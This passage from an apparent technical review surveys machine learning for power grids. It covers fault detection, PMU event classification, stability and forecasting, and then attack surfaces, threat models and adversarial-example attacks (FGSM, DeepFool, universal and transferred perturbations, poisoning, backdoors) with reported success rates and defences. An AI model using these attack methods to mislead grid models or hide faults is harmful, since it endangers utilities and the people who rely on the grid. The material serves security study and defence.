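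The MLP is fast enough, taking about 7 millionths of a second to classify a window, not counting the time to collect and transmit the data. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The MLP reported a fault in only 3 of 117,286 windows from before a fault, but a relay that checked 200 windows a second would check about 17 million a day and, at the same rate, raise about 440 false alarms. This is not an estimate of false trips, because a real relay would wait for several windows to agree before tripping. Oelhaf and colleagues also warn against treating the false alarm rate as a false trip rate.

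### Power quality

Customers' equipment can malfunction even when nothing on the grid has failed. The voltage may dip for a tenth of a second when a large motor starts, or carry harmonics, which are extra frequencies at multiples of 50 or 60 hertz. Conventional meters detect these disturbances with thresholds. For example, a fall below 90% of normal voltage usually counts as a dip. A CNN would identify the disturbance, including combinations such as a dip with harmonics, from a few cycles of the waveform or a spectrogram. The dip is over before anyone can respond, so the label mainly helps engineers trace the cause.

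Researchers often generate their training data from formulas. They can simulate a voltage dip by multiplying sin(2π·50·t) by (1 − a) between a chosen start and end, with a drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.9. A network that scores nearly 100% on such data has learned to distinguish a handful of formulas. On a real feeder, the depth of a dip changes as motors slow down and draw more current, and the three phases rarely dip equally. The logs may also contain different labels for the same event, which doesn't happen when the label comes from the formula.

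### Events across a region

If a large generator trips, frequency falls across the whole interconnected grid within seconds. A short circuit causes a deep voltage dip nearby and much less change in frequency. Operators can use a model to identify what has just happened from such differences. The model takes PMU data as input and outputs a label such as "generator trip" or "line trip".

Classifying grid events from PMU data is useful when other systems fail. *Learning Latent Interactions for Event classification via Graph Neural Networks* (2020) points out that SCADA was not working properly during the 2003 North American blackout, and that a model trained on PMU data could have kept operators partly informed then. Earlier methods used hand-designed features. One, developed on Korean PMU data, used wavelets to compare voltage and frequency signals.

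Research on grid events has a stronger basis than most work on faults because much of it uses field data. Shi and colleagues trained their CNN on labeled measurements of thousands of real events, recorded by hundreds of PMUs in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern United States. They report high accuracy from sorting the PMUs and using a training method meant to stop the network from memorizing its examples.

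*Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (2020) used two years of voltage and frequency data from several tens of PMUs across the country. It turned each series of readings into an image called a Markov transition field, which a CNN then classified. Software makes the image by sorting the readings into ranges, such as low, normal and high, and counting how often a reading in one range follows a reading in another. The pixel in row i and column j shows how often a reading in the range at moment i is followed by one in the range at moment j. Because these frequencies are counted over the whole series, a single noisy reading should have little effect.

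Both projects used recordings of real past events. They show that a CNN can recognize such events, but not that it helps operators make better decisions during an emergency.

### How close to voltage collapse

Voltage can collapse when a region demands more power than its lines can deliver. In a simple case, a source with a voltage of 1.00 feeds a load through a line of reactance X. If the load draws no reactive power, the line can deliver at most 1/(2X). With X = 0.5, the limit is 1.00, and the load voltage V follows from V² = (1 + √(1 − P²))/2, where P is the power delivered.

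| Power delivered | Voltage at the load |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 |

The first increase of 0.20 lowers the voltage by about 0.05 and the second by almost 0.19. Above 1.00 the equation has no solution, and on a real grid the voltage would collapse. An operator who looked only at the voltage would get little warning, so the remaining margin, which is 0.20 when the line delivers 0.80, is more useful.

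Conventional software finds the margin by raising the simulated load step by step until the power-flow equations have no solution, then repeating this for the loss of each important line or generator. That takes a lot of computing on a grid with thousands of substations. A CNN can learn from the results of many such runs and then estimate the margin almost instantly from present voltages and flows. Researchers use the same approach to predict transient stability, which is whether generators will stay synchronized after a fault. That prediction is needed within about a second.

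This kind of network learns to reproduce the results of the simulator that generated its examples. If the simulator models air conditioners wrongly during a voltage dip, the network will make the same mistake, and testing it on more runs of the same simulator won't reveal the problem. Stewart and colleagues describe a safer arrangement for optimization, in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation checks it. For stability, the network could pick out the most dangerous cases for the full simulation to confirm, but a dangerous case that it ranked as harmless would still go unchecked.

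### Load, wind and sun

Forecasts leave the most time to act, from a few minutes to a week. The input is recent load or generation, usually with weather forecasts and calendar data, and the output is the predicted megawatts for each coming interval. A CNN can take two weeks of hourly load as an array of 14 rows by 24 columns, so that a filter covering several rows compares the same hour on successive days. Stewart and colleagues say machine-learning models now often outperform classical statistical ones.

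The best-documented example in daily use is a pair of forecasting tools at ERCOT, which operates the grid that carries about 90% of the electric load in Texas. Neither tool is a CNN. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one tool that forecasts how much energy the state's batteries hold and another that forecasts demand from large flexible loads. Both update every hour and look two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models, most of them built from decision trees, and an LSTM network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

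Forecasting solar power from pictures of the sky is a more natural use of CNNs. A cloud can cut a solar farm's output within a minute, too fast for an ordinary weather forecast to capture. A fisheye camera at the site photographs the whole sky, and a network uses the last few pictures to estimate output some minutes ahead. The baseline is *persistence*, which assumes that conditions will stay the same apart from the sun's movement. If persistence is typically wrong by 10 megawatts and the network by 8, the network's *skill* is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. Because skill is based on average error, it can hide the failure that matters most. A network can score reasonably well by roughly repeating the present output, but that forecast is worst just as a cloud arrives.

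### Simulated faults and real ones

Most of the high scores for faults come from simulation. In *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) examined 119 studies, nearly all from 2020 to 2024, and concluded that real-world performance is still insufficiently validated. The same team reports in a 2026 paper that only about 19 of those studies (16%) used real data and two (1.7%) released code or models. More than half did not state the sampling frequency.

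Researchers need simulation because real faults are rare, but the simulated signals in the 2026 benchmark had no noise, timing errors or missing data. The benchmark also contained none of the harmless disturbances that a relay must ignore, such as the surge of current when a transformer is switched on. The researchers took the windows from the 80 milliseconds on either side of each fault. They could do this only because the simulator had recorded when the fault began, which a real relay would first have to detect.

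The models' scores on clean data did not predict how they performed when Oelhaf and colleagues added noise, timing errors and a simple imitation of *saturation* to the test data. In saturation, a heavy fault current overwhelms the current transformer and flattens the peaks of the signal. The MLP still classified faults well, with a macro-F1 of at least 0.959, but its average location error rose from 10.2% to 24.4% in the worst case, about as bad as guessing the middle of the line. A method based on decision trees had a larger location error on clean data, 14.8%, but a smaller one in its worst case, 20.6%. It did far worse than the MLP in classification, where its score fell from 0.745 to 0.274 under heavy noise. The team did not run these tests on the CNN, so its score of 0.999 applies only to clean signals.

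The way researchers split the data into training and test sets can inflate scores further. The benchmark's 20-millisecond windows start 5 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows share three quarters of their samples. A random split would put near-copies in both sets. Oelhaf and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the windows from one simulated fault in the same set. Every fault still came from the same grid layout, so the scores don't measure how well a model would perform after a utility built a new line.

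Better simulation can fix some of these omissions, but some evidence has to come from the field. A utility could run a model alongside its existing relays, without connecting it to a breaker, and record what it would have done. If the model runs for T relay-years without a false trip, the 95% upper limit on its false-trip rate is about 3/T per relay-year. Showing with 95% confidence that a relay would trip falsely less than once a century therefore takes about 300 relay-years without a false trip, such as a hundred relays for three years.

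### Do these models run the grid?

Automatic devices have run parts of the grid for decades, but the relay that opens a breaker normally follows fixed settings that engineers can test against a standard. Most of the evidence for learned models concerns research or tools that advise people. Claims that AI runs the grid combine these very different uses.

| Task | Usual method | Status of learned models |
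|---|---|---|
| Tripping a faulted line | Relays, automatically | Research, mostly on simulated data |
| Naming power-quality disturbances | Meters with thresholds | Research; ERCOT lists it as a possible use |
| Identifying events from PMUs | Software that alerts operators | Research on field data; utilities are exploring it |
| Judging stability | Simulation that advises operators | Research; ERCOT lists it as a possible use |
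| Forecasting load and generation | Statistical and weather models | In daily use as advice |

Stewart and colleagues report that many control centres use PMU software to detect oscillations and events, but that people are still exploring machine learning for this purpose. ERCOT likewise lists tracing the source of an oscillation as a potential application.

Grid operators have described their progress with AI cautiously. PJM (2024), which runs the largest US electricity market, wrote after its own experiments that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". A working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, studied the technology from 2022 to 2024, partly because operators needed to know how mature it was and how widely others had adopted it. Utility Dive later found more enthusiasm, quoting an EPRI director who said that executives sceptical of AI five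 years earlier were now using it in innovative projects, though such projects can still be far from use in a control room.

In August 2025, ERCOT described problems that explain some of the delay. Much of its data was incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, few of its staff were ready to build machine-learning tools, and security rules limited its use of cloud computing. It also said adoption had been slow partly because people found the models' decisions hard to interpret.

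The California grid operator is further along with a tool for a different job, helping staff work through reports of planned and unplanned outages. Stewart and colleagues describe a pilot of the tool, an assistant called Genie that combines generative AI, machine learning and written rules. The staff still make the decisions.

The closest example to automatic action that Stewart and colleagues describe is at Entergy Louisiana, where an AI system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. But crews have to replace the transformers, and utilities have long had switches that reroute power by ordinary rules, so it is unclear how much a learned model decided. Stewart and colleagues also say that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimization.

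A model can affect the grid without controlling any equipment, though, if its output becomes an input to software that does. ERCOT's dispatch software calculates how much each generator should produce and sets prices in the real-time market. ERCOT found that most of its price anomalies came from erroneous data entering that software, and that some of the problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. It is now developing a tool to detect these problems using statistical tests, LSTMs and transformers. A wrong forecast entering the same software could change generators' instructions before any operator questioned it.

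## What "attack surface" means for a model in a grid

Someone could cause a wrong forecast or a missed crack on purpose. To do so, they would need a weakness in the system and a way to reach it. Four terms help to keep these apart:

- A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an adversary could use.
- The *attack surface* is all the points at which an adversary could influence the system or extract information from it.
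- *Exposure* is how easily real adversaries can get to those points.
- *Risk* combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be.

Suppose a utility uses a CNN to find cracked insulators, and a researcher can make it miss 95 of 100 cracks by making changes to the image files that are too small for anyone to notice. The model is very vulnerable. But the drone pilot brings the files in on an encrypted card, and only six employees can log in to the server that stores them. The card, the server, the model file and the list of results are part of the attack surface, but their exposure is low.

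If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone gets in and tries this attack, and a success would cost $2 million, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.95 × $2 million, or $1,900 a year. If the utility then lets contractors upload photographs through a website, and the chance of an attempt rises to 1 in 20, the expected loss becomes $95,000 a year, although the model is the same. Replacing it with a model that the attack fools only 10% of the time would cut the loss to $10,000, with the website still open. Nobody knows such probabilities well in practice, but the example shows why an attack's success rate in a laboratory is not a measure of risk.

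### From the first photograph to the repair order

BIML (2020), a machine-learning security research group, identified 78 risks by examining nine components of a generic system. The table below examines the insulator model in a similar way. "Ordinary controls" are measures such as passwords, permissions, encryption, digital signatures, locks and logs.

| Point | What an adversary could do | Access required | Do ordinary controls cover it? |
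|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Add or alter training photographs | The image archive, or a public source the utility copies from | The archive, yes; public sources, no |
| Labels | Mark cracked insulators as intact | A labeller's account or job | Partly; logs show who chose a label, not whether it is right |
| Pretrained weights | Supply a model with hidden behaviour | The supplier or the download site | Partly; a signature proves where the file came from, not how it behaves |
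| Training pipeline | Change the training code or a library it uses | A developer's account, or a library's maintainer | Mostly |
| Model file | Replace or copy the weights | The server's storage | Yes |
| Edge device | Remove the device and read or replace its model | Physical possession or a maintenance connection | Partly; locks are weaker on a pole than in a control room |
| Sensor or scene | Move the camera or change what it photographs | Presence near the tower | Hardly |
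| Communication link | Alter or delay data on its way | A position on the network | Yes, if the equipment supports encryption and authentication |
| Output | Change a result, or collect many results to copy the model | The results database, or an account that can send queries | Mostly; limits on queries also help |
| Work order | Cancel or postpone a repair | The maintenance system | Yes |

Ordinary security covers much of this surface. *Threats through use*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, considers that ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, fully covers technical access control. Access is nearly the whole problem for the model file and the work order, because an attacker has to open a file to change it.

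The gaps are where an adversary already has permission or doesn't need it. A dishonest labeller has a valid password. The tower stands in an open field, so the guarded network in the example doesn't protect the scene in front of the camera. But tampering with the scene requires travelling to each tower, whereas someone inside the server could alter thousands of photographs at once.

*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) matches attacks with three kinds of control: authentication (checking that users and data are genuine), authorization (deciding who or what may influence the model or see its answers) and accounting (logging its use). The only control it lists against altered inputs is authentication, which it defines to include checking whether the data is valid. These checks should stop an impostor's message and might catch a crude forgery.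 But if someone has tampered with a tower, they would not stop a genuine camera from sending an authentic photograph of it.

An attack at either of the last two points can prevent a repair even when the model is right, so making the model harder to fool would not help. Stewart and colleagues give the example of an adversary who changes the model's maintenance recommendations after it has made them, so that the utility puts off necessary repairs.

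### What the adversary wants, knows and can reach

A *threat model* is a statement of what an adversary wants, knows, can reach and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, provides terms for writing one. It classifies attacks by whether they take place during training or use, and by the adversary's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

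Attacks on predictive models, which include CNNs, can be grouped by three goals. An *integrity* attack makes the model give wrong answers that suit the adversary, such as "intact" for a cracked insulator. An *availability* attack stops users from getting timely, reliable results, for example with inputs that take the network unusually long to process. A *privacy* attack extracts information about the training data or the model itself, which security engineers would more often call a breach of confidentiality. An adversary who copies an inspection model can practise attacks on the copy, although the copying itself doesn't damage a power line.

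The taxonomy also lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs it receives in use. The fifth is the ability to query the model and receive answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can't choose the labels of the training examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and it normally requires control over both the training data and the inputs in use. Someone who can reach the tower but not the training archive would therefore need an accomplice or another way to plant the backdoor, such as altering the source code.

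An adversary with *white-box* knowledge knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. An adversary with *black-box* knowledge knows almost nothing about the model but may be able to send it queries. *Grey-box* knowledge is anything in between, such as knowing the design but not the weights.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, while Sánchez and colleagues consider grey-box conditions more common in practice. Sánchez and colleagues are probably closer to the truth for a grid. An outsider normally can't query a utility's inspection model the way anyone can query a public web service, but may well know which product the utility uses, because vendors often name their customers.

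A threat model for the insulator CNN might read: "The adversary wants cracks on one line to go unnoticed, knows which product the utility bought but not its weights, and can alter towers but not files." A test in which researchers change image files using the model's exact weights doesn't address this threat. It is still worth doing because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, such white-box attacks test a system against the worst case.

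Sánchez and colleagues reviewed 34 papers on attacks against learned models in smart grids. Ten covered only white-box attacks, eight only black-box and six only grey-box, and the other ten covered more than one kind. Nearly all covered integrity, and only two covered availability. Four describe training a substitute model and then trying the attack on the real target, which assumes the adversary has suitable training data. Only one paper covered image recognition, so the grid literature of that period contains little about inspection cameras, the more widely deployed use.

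### How buying a model changes the surface

A utility can adopt a model by building one, buying a tool that contains one or installing an edge device. Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory show a fourth route in a diagram, which is buying a model on its own. Each route leaves different points under the utility's control.

| Route | What the utility controls | What it has to take on trust |
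|---|---|---|
| Build the model | Every point, apart from any pretrained weights or outside data and libraries | The suppliers of those parts |
| Buy a model | The model file, the inputs and the outputs | The training data, labels and pipeline |
| Buy a tool with a model inside | The inputs and what staff do with the outputs | Also the model file and its updates, and the vendor's servers if the tool runs there |
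| Install an edge device with AI | The device's location and network connection | Also the hardware and the software built into it |

Buying a model moves part of the attack surface to the vendor without making it smaller. The vendor may guard that part better than a small utility could, but one breach there could affect all of its customers. Stewart and colleagues say small utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed, so they may also struggle to get the training records needed to check for tampering. A utility that builds its own model can inspect its training records but has to protect them itself.

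Edge devices add physical exposure, because the owner can't keep strangers away from a device on a pole or an outside wall. Itron, a meter manufacturer, is adding NVIDIA computing modules to a platform that already supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run at the meter. If many meters carry the same model, a person who removes one meter and reads its memory could gain white-box knowledge of the model in all of them. Encrypted storage makes this harder.

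The route also doesn't determine where the model runs, since a bought tool could run in the vendor's cloud or on the utility's own computers. In their classification of locations, Stewart and colleagues match the public cloud with low-consequence uses and edge devices with high-consequence ones. Edge devices suit decisions that can't wait for a distant server, but they are among the hardest places to guard, and some of the most consequential models run on them.

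### The OWASP list

Stewart and colleagues applied OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* to a range of uses of AI on a grid to find out what could go wrong. These are their examples for models that predict when equipment needs maintenance.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | False temperature or vibration readings cause missed maintenance |
| ML02 Data poisoning | Altered training data gives a misleading pattern of failures |
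| ML03 Model inversion | An adversary reconstructs private data on equipment stress |
| ML04 Membership inference | An adversary learns whether a substation's failures were in the training data |
| ML05 Model theft | An adversary copies the model to guess upcoming outages |
| ML06 AI supply chain attack | A supplier's model suppresses alerts for selected failures |
| ML07 Transfer learning attack | A pretrained model ignores serious transformer wear |
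| ML08 Model skewing | Maintenance staff's corrections teach the model to ignore outliers |
| ML09 Output integrity attack | An adversary changes recommendations to delay repairs |
| ML10 Model poisoning | Altered weights make the model less sensitive to overheating |

The list is a useful set of prompts, but its entries overlap, so it is a poor basis for counting threats. A pretrained model with hidden behaviour could come under ML06, ML07 or ML10. The example for ML08 could happen without an adversary, since the maintenance staff may be acting in good faith. OWASP also describes the list as a draft that changes frequently.

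Stewart and colleagues sometimes mislabel the list as one for large language models. They also write that it highlights prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in text to mislead a language model, but none of the ten entries covers that. In their appendix, the row labelled "Cybersecurity Ops" is actually about thermostats and household energy use.

For each use, they rated how serious the consequences would be if an adversary succeeded. They rated predictive maintenance lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest. Their colour key labels these ratings "consequence or risk", but the ratings leave out how likely an adversary is to reach the model. An autonomous controller on an isolated network could pose less risk than a maintenance model with a public upload page.

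### A stolen password and a foggy morning

An intruder who steals an operator's SCADA password could change the voltage readings that go into a CNN for identifying disturbances. This is *false data injection*, the falsification of grid measurements to misrepresent the grid's state to the control room or a model. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 as evidence that grid intrusions can have physical consequences.

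Whether this is an attack on the model depends on what the intruder does with the access. If the intruder changes a reading of 0.60 to 1.00, the voltage dip disappears from the data, and the CNN, a simple threshold and an engineer would all miss it. Replacing the model wouldn't help. But the intruder might instead change many readings by about 0.01, in a pattern calculated to make the CNN label the dip as normal. A threshold at 0.90 would still detect the dip, so this attack exploits a weakness in the CNN in addition to the access the password gave.

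The readings are part of the model's attack surface in both cases, and better protection of passwords would help against both. Vassilev and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Their taxonomy therefore covers the calculated pattern but not the theft of the password. Sánchez and colleagues blur the distinction somewhat by calling adversarial attacks a refined form of false data injection. A useful test when counting attacks on AI is whether the same false data would also have misled the method that the model replaced.

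A smoke-detection model can also miss a fire without being attacked, because fog has turned the picture grey. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures of this kind, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. Stewart and colleagues list a similar problem, models that fail as grid conditions change, under operational risks rather than cybersecurity. But the missed fire is as dangerous as one hidden by an adversary, and the taxonomy's definition of risk covers any potential "circumstance or event", which includes fog.

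The failure is also a vulnerability if someone can exploit it. An arsonist who knew about it could do so by waiting for a foggy morning, without touching the camera, the network or the model. The utility can use weather records to estimate how often fog will blind its cameras, but not how often a fire will start on a foggy morning if an arsonist is choosing the day.

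## Inputs altered to mislead a model

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. An adversary can choose every change for its effect on the model, whereas the blur from fog is random with respect to the model. Adversarial changes no larger than ordinary noise can therefore do far more damage than the noise would.

### How small changes add up

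Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 1,000 voltage samples by a weight and adds the results. It classifies the signal as a disturbance if the total is above zero and as normal if it is below. A real voltage dip scores 0.08. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their absolute values average 0.01, which makes the sum of the absolute values 10.

An adversary can change each sample by at most 0.01, which is 1% of normal voltage. The adversary lowers the samples with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so every change reduces the score. Together, the changes reduce it by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, to −0.02, and the model classifies the signal as normal. In general, if each input can change by at most ε, the score can shift by up to ε·(|w(1)| + |w(2)| + … + |w(N)|).

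The number of inputs matters as much as the size of the change. With only 100 samples and weights of the same size, the largest possible shift would be 0.01, and the model would still detect the dip.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the changes it makes to the output cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each of the 1,000 samples moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.003, which is a twenty-fifth of the shift needed to hide the dip.

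A CNN behaves almost like a linear model when changes to its inputs are too small to switch many of its ReLUs on or off. The gradient of the score with respect to each input then serves as that input's weight. In *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, Song, Tan and colleagues compared random and calculated changes on a CNN that predicts whether a simulated grid will stay stable. Both kinds could change any reading by up to a fifth of normal voltage. The CNN's accuracy was 99.3% with random changes and 45.4% with calculated ones.

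### Calculating the changes

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) moves every reading by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. An adversary can find that direction by using the model's weights to compute the gradient of the error with respect to each reading. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. An attack is *targeted* if the adversary wants a particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer.

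All three methods start from a particular input, so the adversary has to know the readings before the model processes them. A *universal* perturbation avoids this because it is one fixed pattern, computed in advance from many examples, that the adversary adds to any signal. In the linear example above, the best pattern depends only on the weights, so it would hide every dip that scored less than 0.1. In a CNN, the gradient varies from one signal to the next, so a fixed pattern usually has to be larger than one made for a single signal.

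An attacker without the model's weights can use a substitute model trained on similar data to calculate the changes to an input, then try them on the target. This *transferred* attack works to the extent that the two models separate the classes in similar ways.

Researchers mainly measure the size of a change by ε, the largest change to any one reading, or by the *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, often given as a share of the signal's own norm. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because a single tall spike can have a large ε but a small norm relative to the signal's.

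### Power quality

Research on these attacks against grid models dates from 2018. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018) showed that altered inputs could mislead models that classified power-quality disturbances and models that forecast the load of buildings. The paper concluded that most machine-learning methods proposed for power systems were vulnerable. Later experiments have generally supported this broad conclusion, although the paper tested only two tasks.

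Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, compared several attacks on one task. Their CNN sorted signals into 17 classes, such as normal, sag (a voltage dip) and flicker, with 98.5% accuracy. All 255,000 signals were generated from formulas, and each had 640 samples covering a fifth of a second.

| Attack | Size of change (share of signal's norm) | Success against the network it was calculated on | Success after transfer |
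|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77% | 88% | Not reported |
| Calculated for each signal, based on DeepFool | 0.5% | 98% | 3.5% to 5.3% |
| Universal | 2.6% | 74% | 72.6% to 76.1% |

The attack calculated for each signal was extremely effective when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. When the altered signals were transferred to another network, they misled it only slightly more often than it misclassified unaltered signals. This makes sense because the method stops as soon as a signal crosses the first network's boundary between classes, and the second network's boundary is slightly different. The universal pattern was about five times as large and worked just as well on networks the attacker had no access to.

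But an attacker needs data to build a universal pattern. Tian and colleagues built theirs from 20,000 signals, and with 5,000 it succeeded only 28% of the time. For the transferred attacks, they assumed the adversary had 5% to 20% of the target's training data. The pattern also tended to make the model give signals from nearly every class the same few labels, especially "notch" (a short nick in the waveform), and a sudden surge in recorded notches would give a utility reason to investigate.

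The universal attack was also faster to apply. Calculating a change for one signal took 0.22 seconds on average, longer than the signal itself, so an attacker with that computer would fall behind a live feed. The universal pattern took half an hour to prepare, but then less than two millionths of a second to add to a signal.

Tian and colleagues defended the network with *adversarial training*, retraining it on altered signals with their correct labels. Ten more rounds of training raised accuracy on altered test signals from 2% to 93%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary signals from 98% to 83%. Out of 1,000 ordinary signals, the network would now mislabel about 170 instead of 15. A utility would have these extra errors every day, but would benefit from the retraining only if someone attacked.

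The 93% figure also overstates the protection, because the altered signals in that test were calculated against the network before retraining. When the team attacked the retrained network afresh, the change needed to mislead it had grown by 200% after three rounds of training, from 0.5% of the signal's norm to about 1.5%. This is a real improvement, but a change of that size is still small.

### The 90.78% result

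Khan, Mynuddin and Nabil (2024), in *AdaptEdge*, tested a universal, targeted attack on the same set of synthetic signals. The attack used one fixed pattern to make a model misclassify signals from one chosen class as another chosen class. It succeeded against ResNet50 up to 90.78% of the time.

That number is the highest success rate. The rate depended heavily on the true class, the class the attacker wanted and the size of the change, and the lowest nonzero rate was 0.08%. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. They had in mind an insider at the equipment manufacturer or the utility, who might also hold the encryption keys.

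The size of the change is a more serious limitation. The top result came at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 decibels, where the perturbation had half the signal's power and about 70% of its amplitude. It was about 500 times as powerful as the noise already in the signals (a ratio of 30 decibels). Khan and colleagues rated this setting the least stealthy of their three but still argued that a person would struggle to tell the result from ordinary disturbances. Even if they are right, a simple automatic check of the waveform's shape would probably detect the change. At their stealthiest setting, 7 decibels, the perturbation still had a fifth of the signal's power.

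The comparison of network designs may be more useful than the headline figure. At 3 decibels, the attack succeeded 80.68% of the time against a smaller CNN and 60.2% against an LSTM network. The LSTM and ResNet50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary signals, at 99.45% and 99.22%, so a utility couldn't have predicted from their accuracy which would resist the attack better.

Adversarial training was the best of the three defences tested. It cut the attack's success rate by an average of 24% at 7 decibels and 43% at 3 decibels. Even a 43% cut would leave the attack on ResNet50 succeeding about half the time. The other two defences, training a second network to imitate the first network's probabilities and reducing the precision of the input, gave less consistent results.

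### Faults and other grid events

Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, tested a less powerful attacker without access to the target model. The target was a small CNN that distinguished faults from the switching of lines and capacitors. Its input was 34 milliseconds of voltage from three places on a simulated grid with nine buses (points where lines, generators or loads connect). The CNN classified 99.5% of ordinary events correctly.

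The attacker trained a substitute model on 150 events and used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to alter new ones. With an ε of 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, the target model misclassified 76% of the altered events. If that scale runs from the trough of the voltage wave to its crest, 0.07 is about 14% of the peak voltage, a noticeable change. The attack was less effective when the attacker had fewer events to train on or could alter fewer of the three measurements.

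The experiment made one part of the attack easier than it would be in practice, because those 150 events came from the same simulation as the target's training data. A real outsider would have to record events on the utility's grid and work out what caused each one.

Niazazari and Livani tried adversarial training as a defence, adding an altered copy of each of the 940 training events. The attack then succeeded only 5% of the time, even with an ε of 0.3. But they tested the retrained network only against FGSM, with changes calculated on the original substitute. The experiment doesn't show how well the network would withstand an attacker who knew about the defence and trained a new substitute with adversarial training, or used another method.

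The most informative experiment on real measurements is in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models* (2022), in which Cheng, Yamashita and Yu attacked the network that Shi and colleagues had developed for PMU data. They used 2,351 labelled samples, recorded by 179 PMUs in the Eastern Interconnection and 41 in the Western Interconnection. Each input covered 12 seconds. An eastern input contained 257,760 numbers, so small changes could add up across far more values than in the linear example.

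An ε of 0.1 cut the accuracy of all four tested versions of the network to below 50%. The published figures imply that scaled readings were typically about 1 in size, so this ε is roughly a tenth of a reading. DeepFool needed much smaller changes. In one example, a change of 0.2% of the signal's norm switched the network's output from "normal", with 99% confidence, to "generator event", with 68% confidence.

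To improve accuracy, Shi and colleagues had sorted the PMUs and used a training method meant to limit memorization. Together, these two features also made the network harder to fool. On the eastern data, FGSM could mislead the plain network half the time by changing each number by about 0.012. With both features, the same success rate required a change of about 0.054. Cheng and colleagues call the gain quite limited, which seems fair, since the larger change is still small.

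Voltage events, such as short circuits on lines, were the hardest to disguise. Hiding one required a change about twice as large as the change needed to make a normal period look like an event. Someone attacking this network would therefore find it easier to cause false alarms than to hide a fault.

This experiment's field data make it more realistic than the simulations, but its assumptions about access are much less realistic. The attacker knew the network's weights, received every PMU's readings before the network did and could change all of them. Cheng and colleagues left attacks made without knowledge of the weights to later work and did not test adversarial training.

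### Forecasts

A forecast is a number rather than a class, so the adversary tries to push the predicted megawatts as far up or down as possible. Chen and colleagues did this to forecasts of building load. Tian and colleagues cite later experiments in which researchers altered the temperatures fed into a load forecast, and one in which an attacker who controlled only part of the network carrying the data could still cause large errors.

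Some of the error that altered inputs cause in load forecasts doesn't come from a weakness in the model. If each extra degree on a hot day adds 300 megawatts of air-conditioning demand, an adversary who raises the temperature forecast by two degrees will add 600 megawatts to any competent load forecast, including one an engineer makes by hand. Experiments that report only the network's error can't separate this effect from a weakness in the network.

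### Could anyone do this to a real grid?

In all these experiments, the researchers changed numbers in a computer. On a real grid, false readings would also have to agree with the other measurements, come from enough sensors and arrive on time.

Physics limits what an adversary can change without being noticed. Suppose two neighbouring buses have voltages of 0.95 and 0.60, and the line between them has a reactance of 0.1. Ignoring differences in phase angle, the current in the line is (0.95 − 0.60)/0.1 = 3.5. If the adversary hides the dip by changing 0.60 to 0.80, the voltages imply a current of 1.5, but the current sensor still reads 3.5. State estimation should detect this mismatch. A change of 0.005 would alter the implied current by only 0.05, which ordinary measurement error might explain. Physical checks are therefore less likely to catch the smallest perturbations than the larger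 ones.

*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, points out that people are not the only check for abnormal changes on a grid, so researchers need to adapt attacks they developed for images. Tian and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both argued that their changes were imperceptible to a human operator, but that is the wrong standard for signals that software checks and people rarely look at.

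Attackers need the most information to make the smallest changes. Cheng and colleagues' change of 0.2% required the model's weights and live readings from every PMU. Tian and colleagues' universal pattern did not require either, but it was five times as large as the changes calculated separately for each signal.

### Testing the objection on voltage stability

Song and colleagues examined how much access each kind of attack would require. They warn that uncritically applying fears from image recognition could hold back useful applications. Their CNN used one second of voltage readings from each of 39 buses after a fault to classify the simulated grid as stable or unstable, with 99.5% accuracy. They let the attacker change readings by up to 0.2 and varied how many buses the attacker controlled.

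The table gives the CNN's accuracy when the attacker knew its weights. UAN and UAP are two ways of making a universal pattern. UAN uses a separate network to generate patterns, and UAP adds up the changes that fool one example after another.

| Attack | Needs the live readings? | Accuracy with 15 buses altered | Accuracy with 20 buses altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 84.2% | 45.5% |
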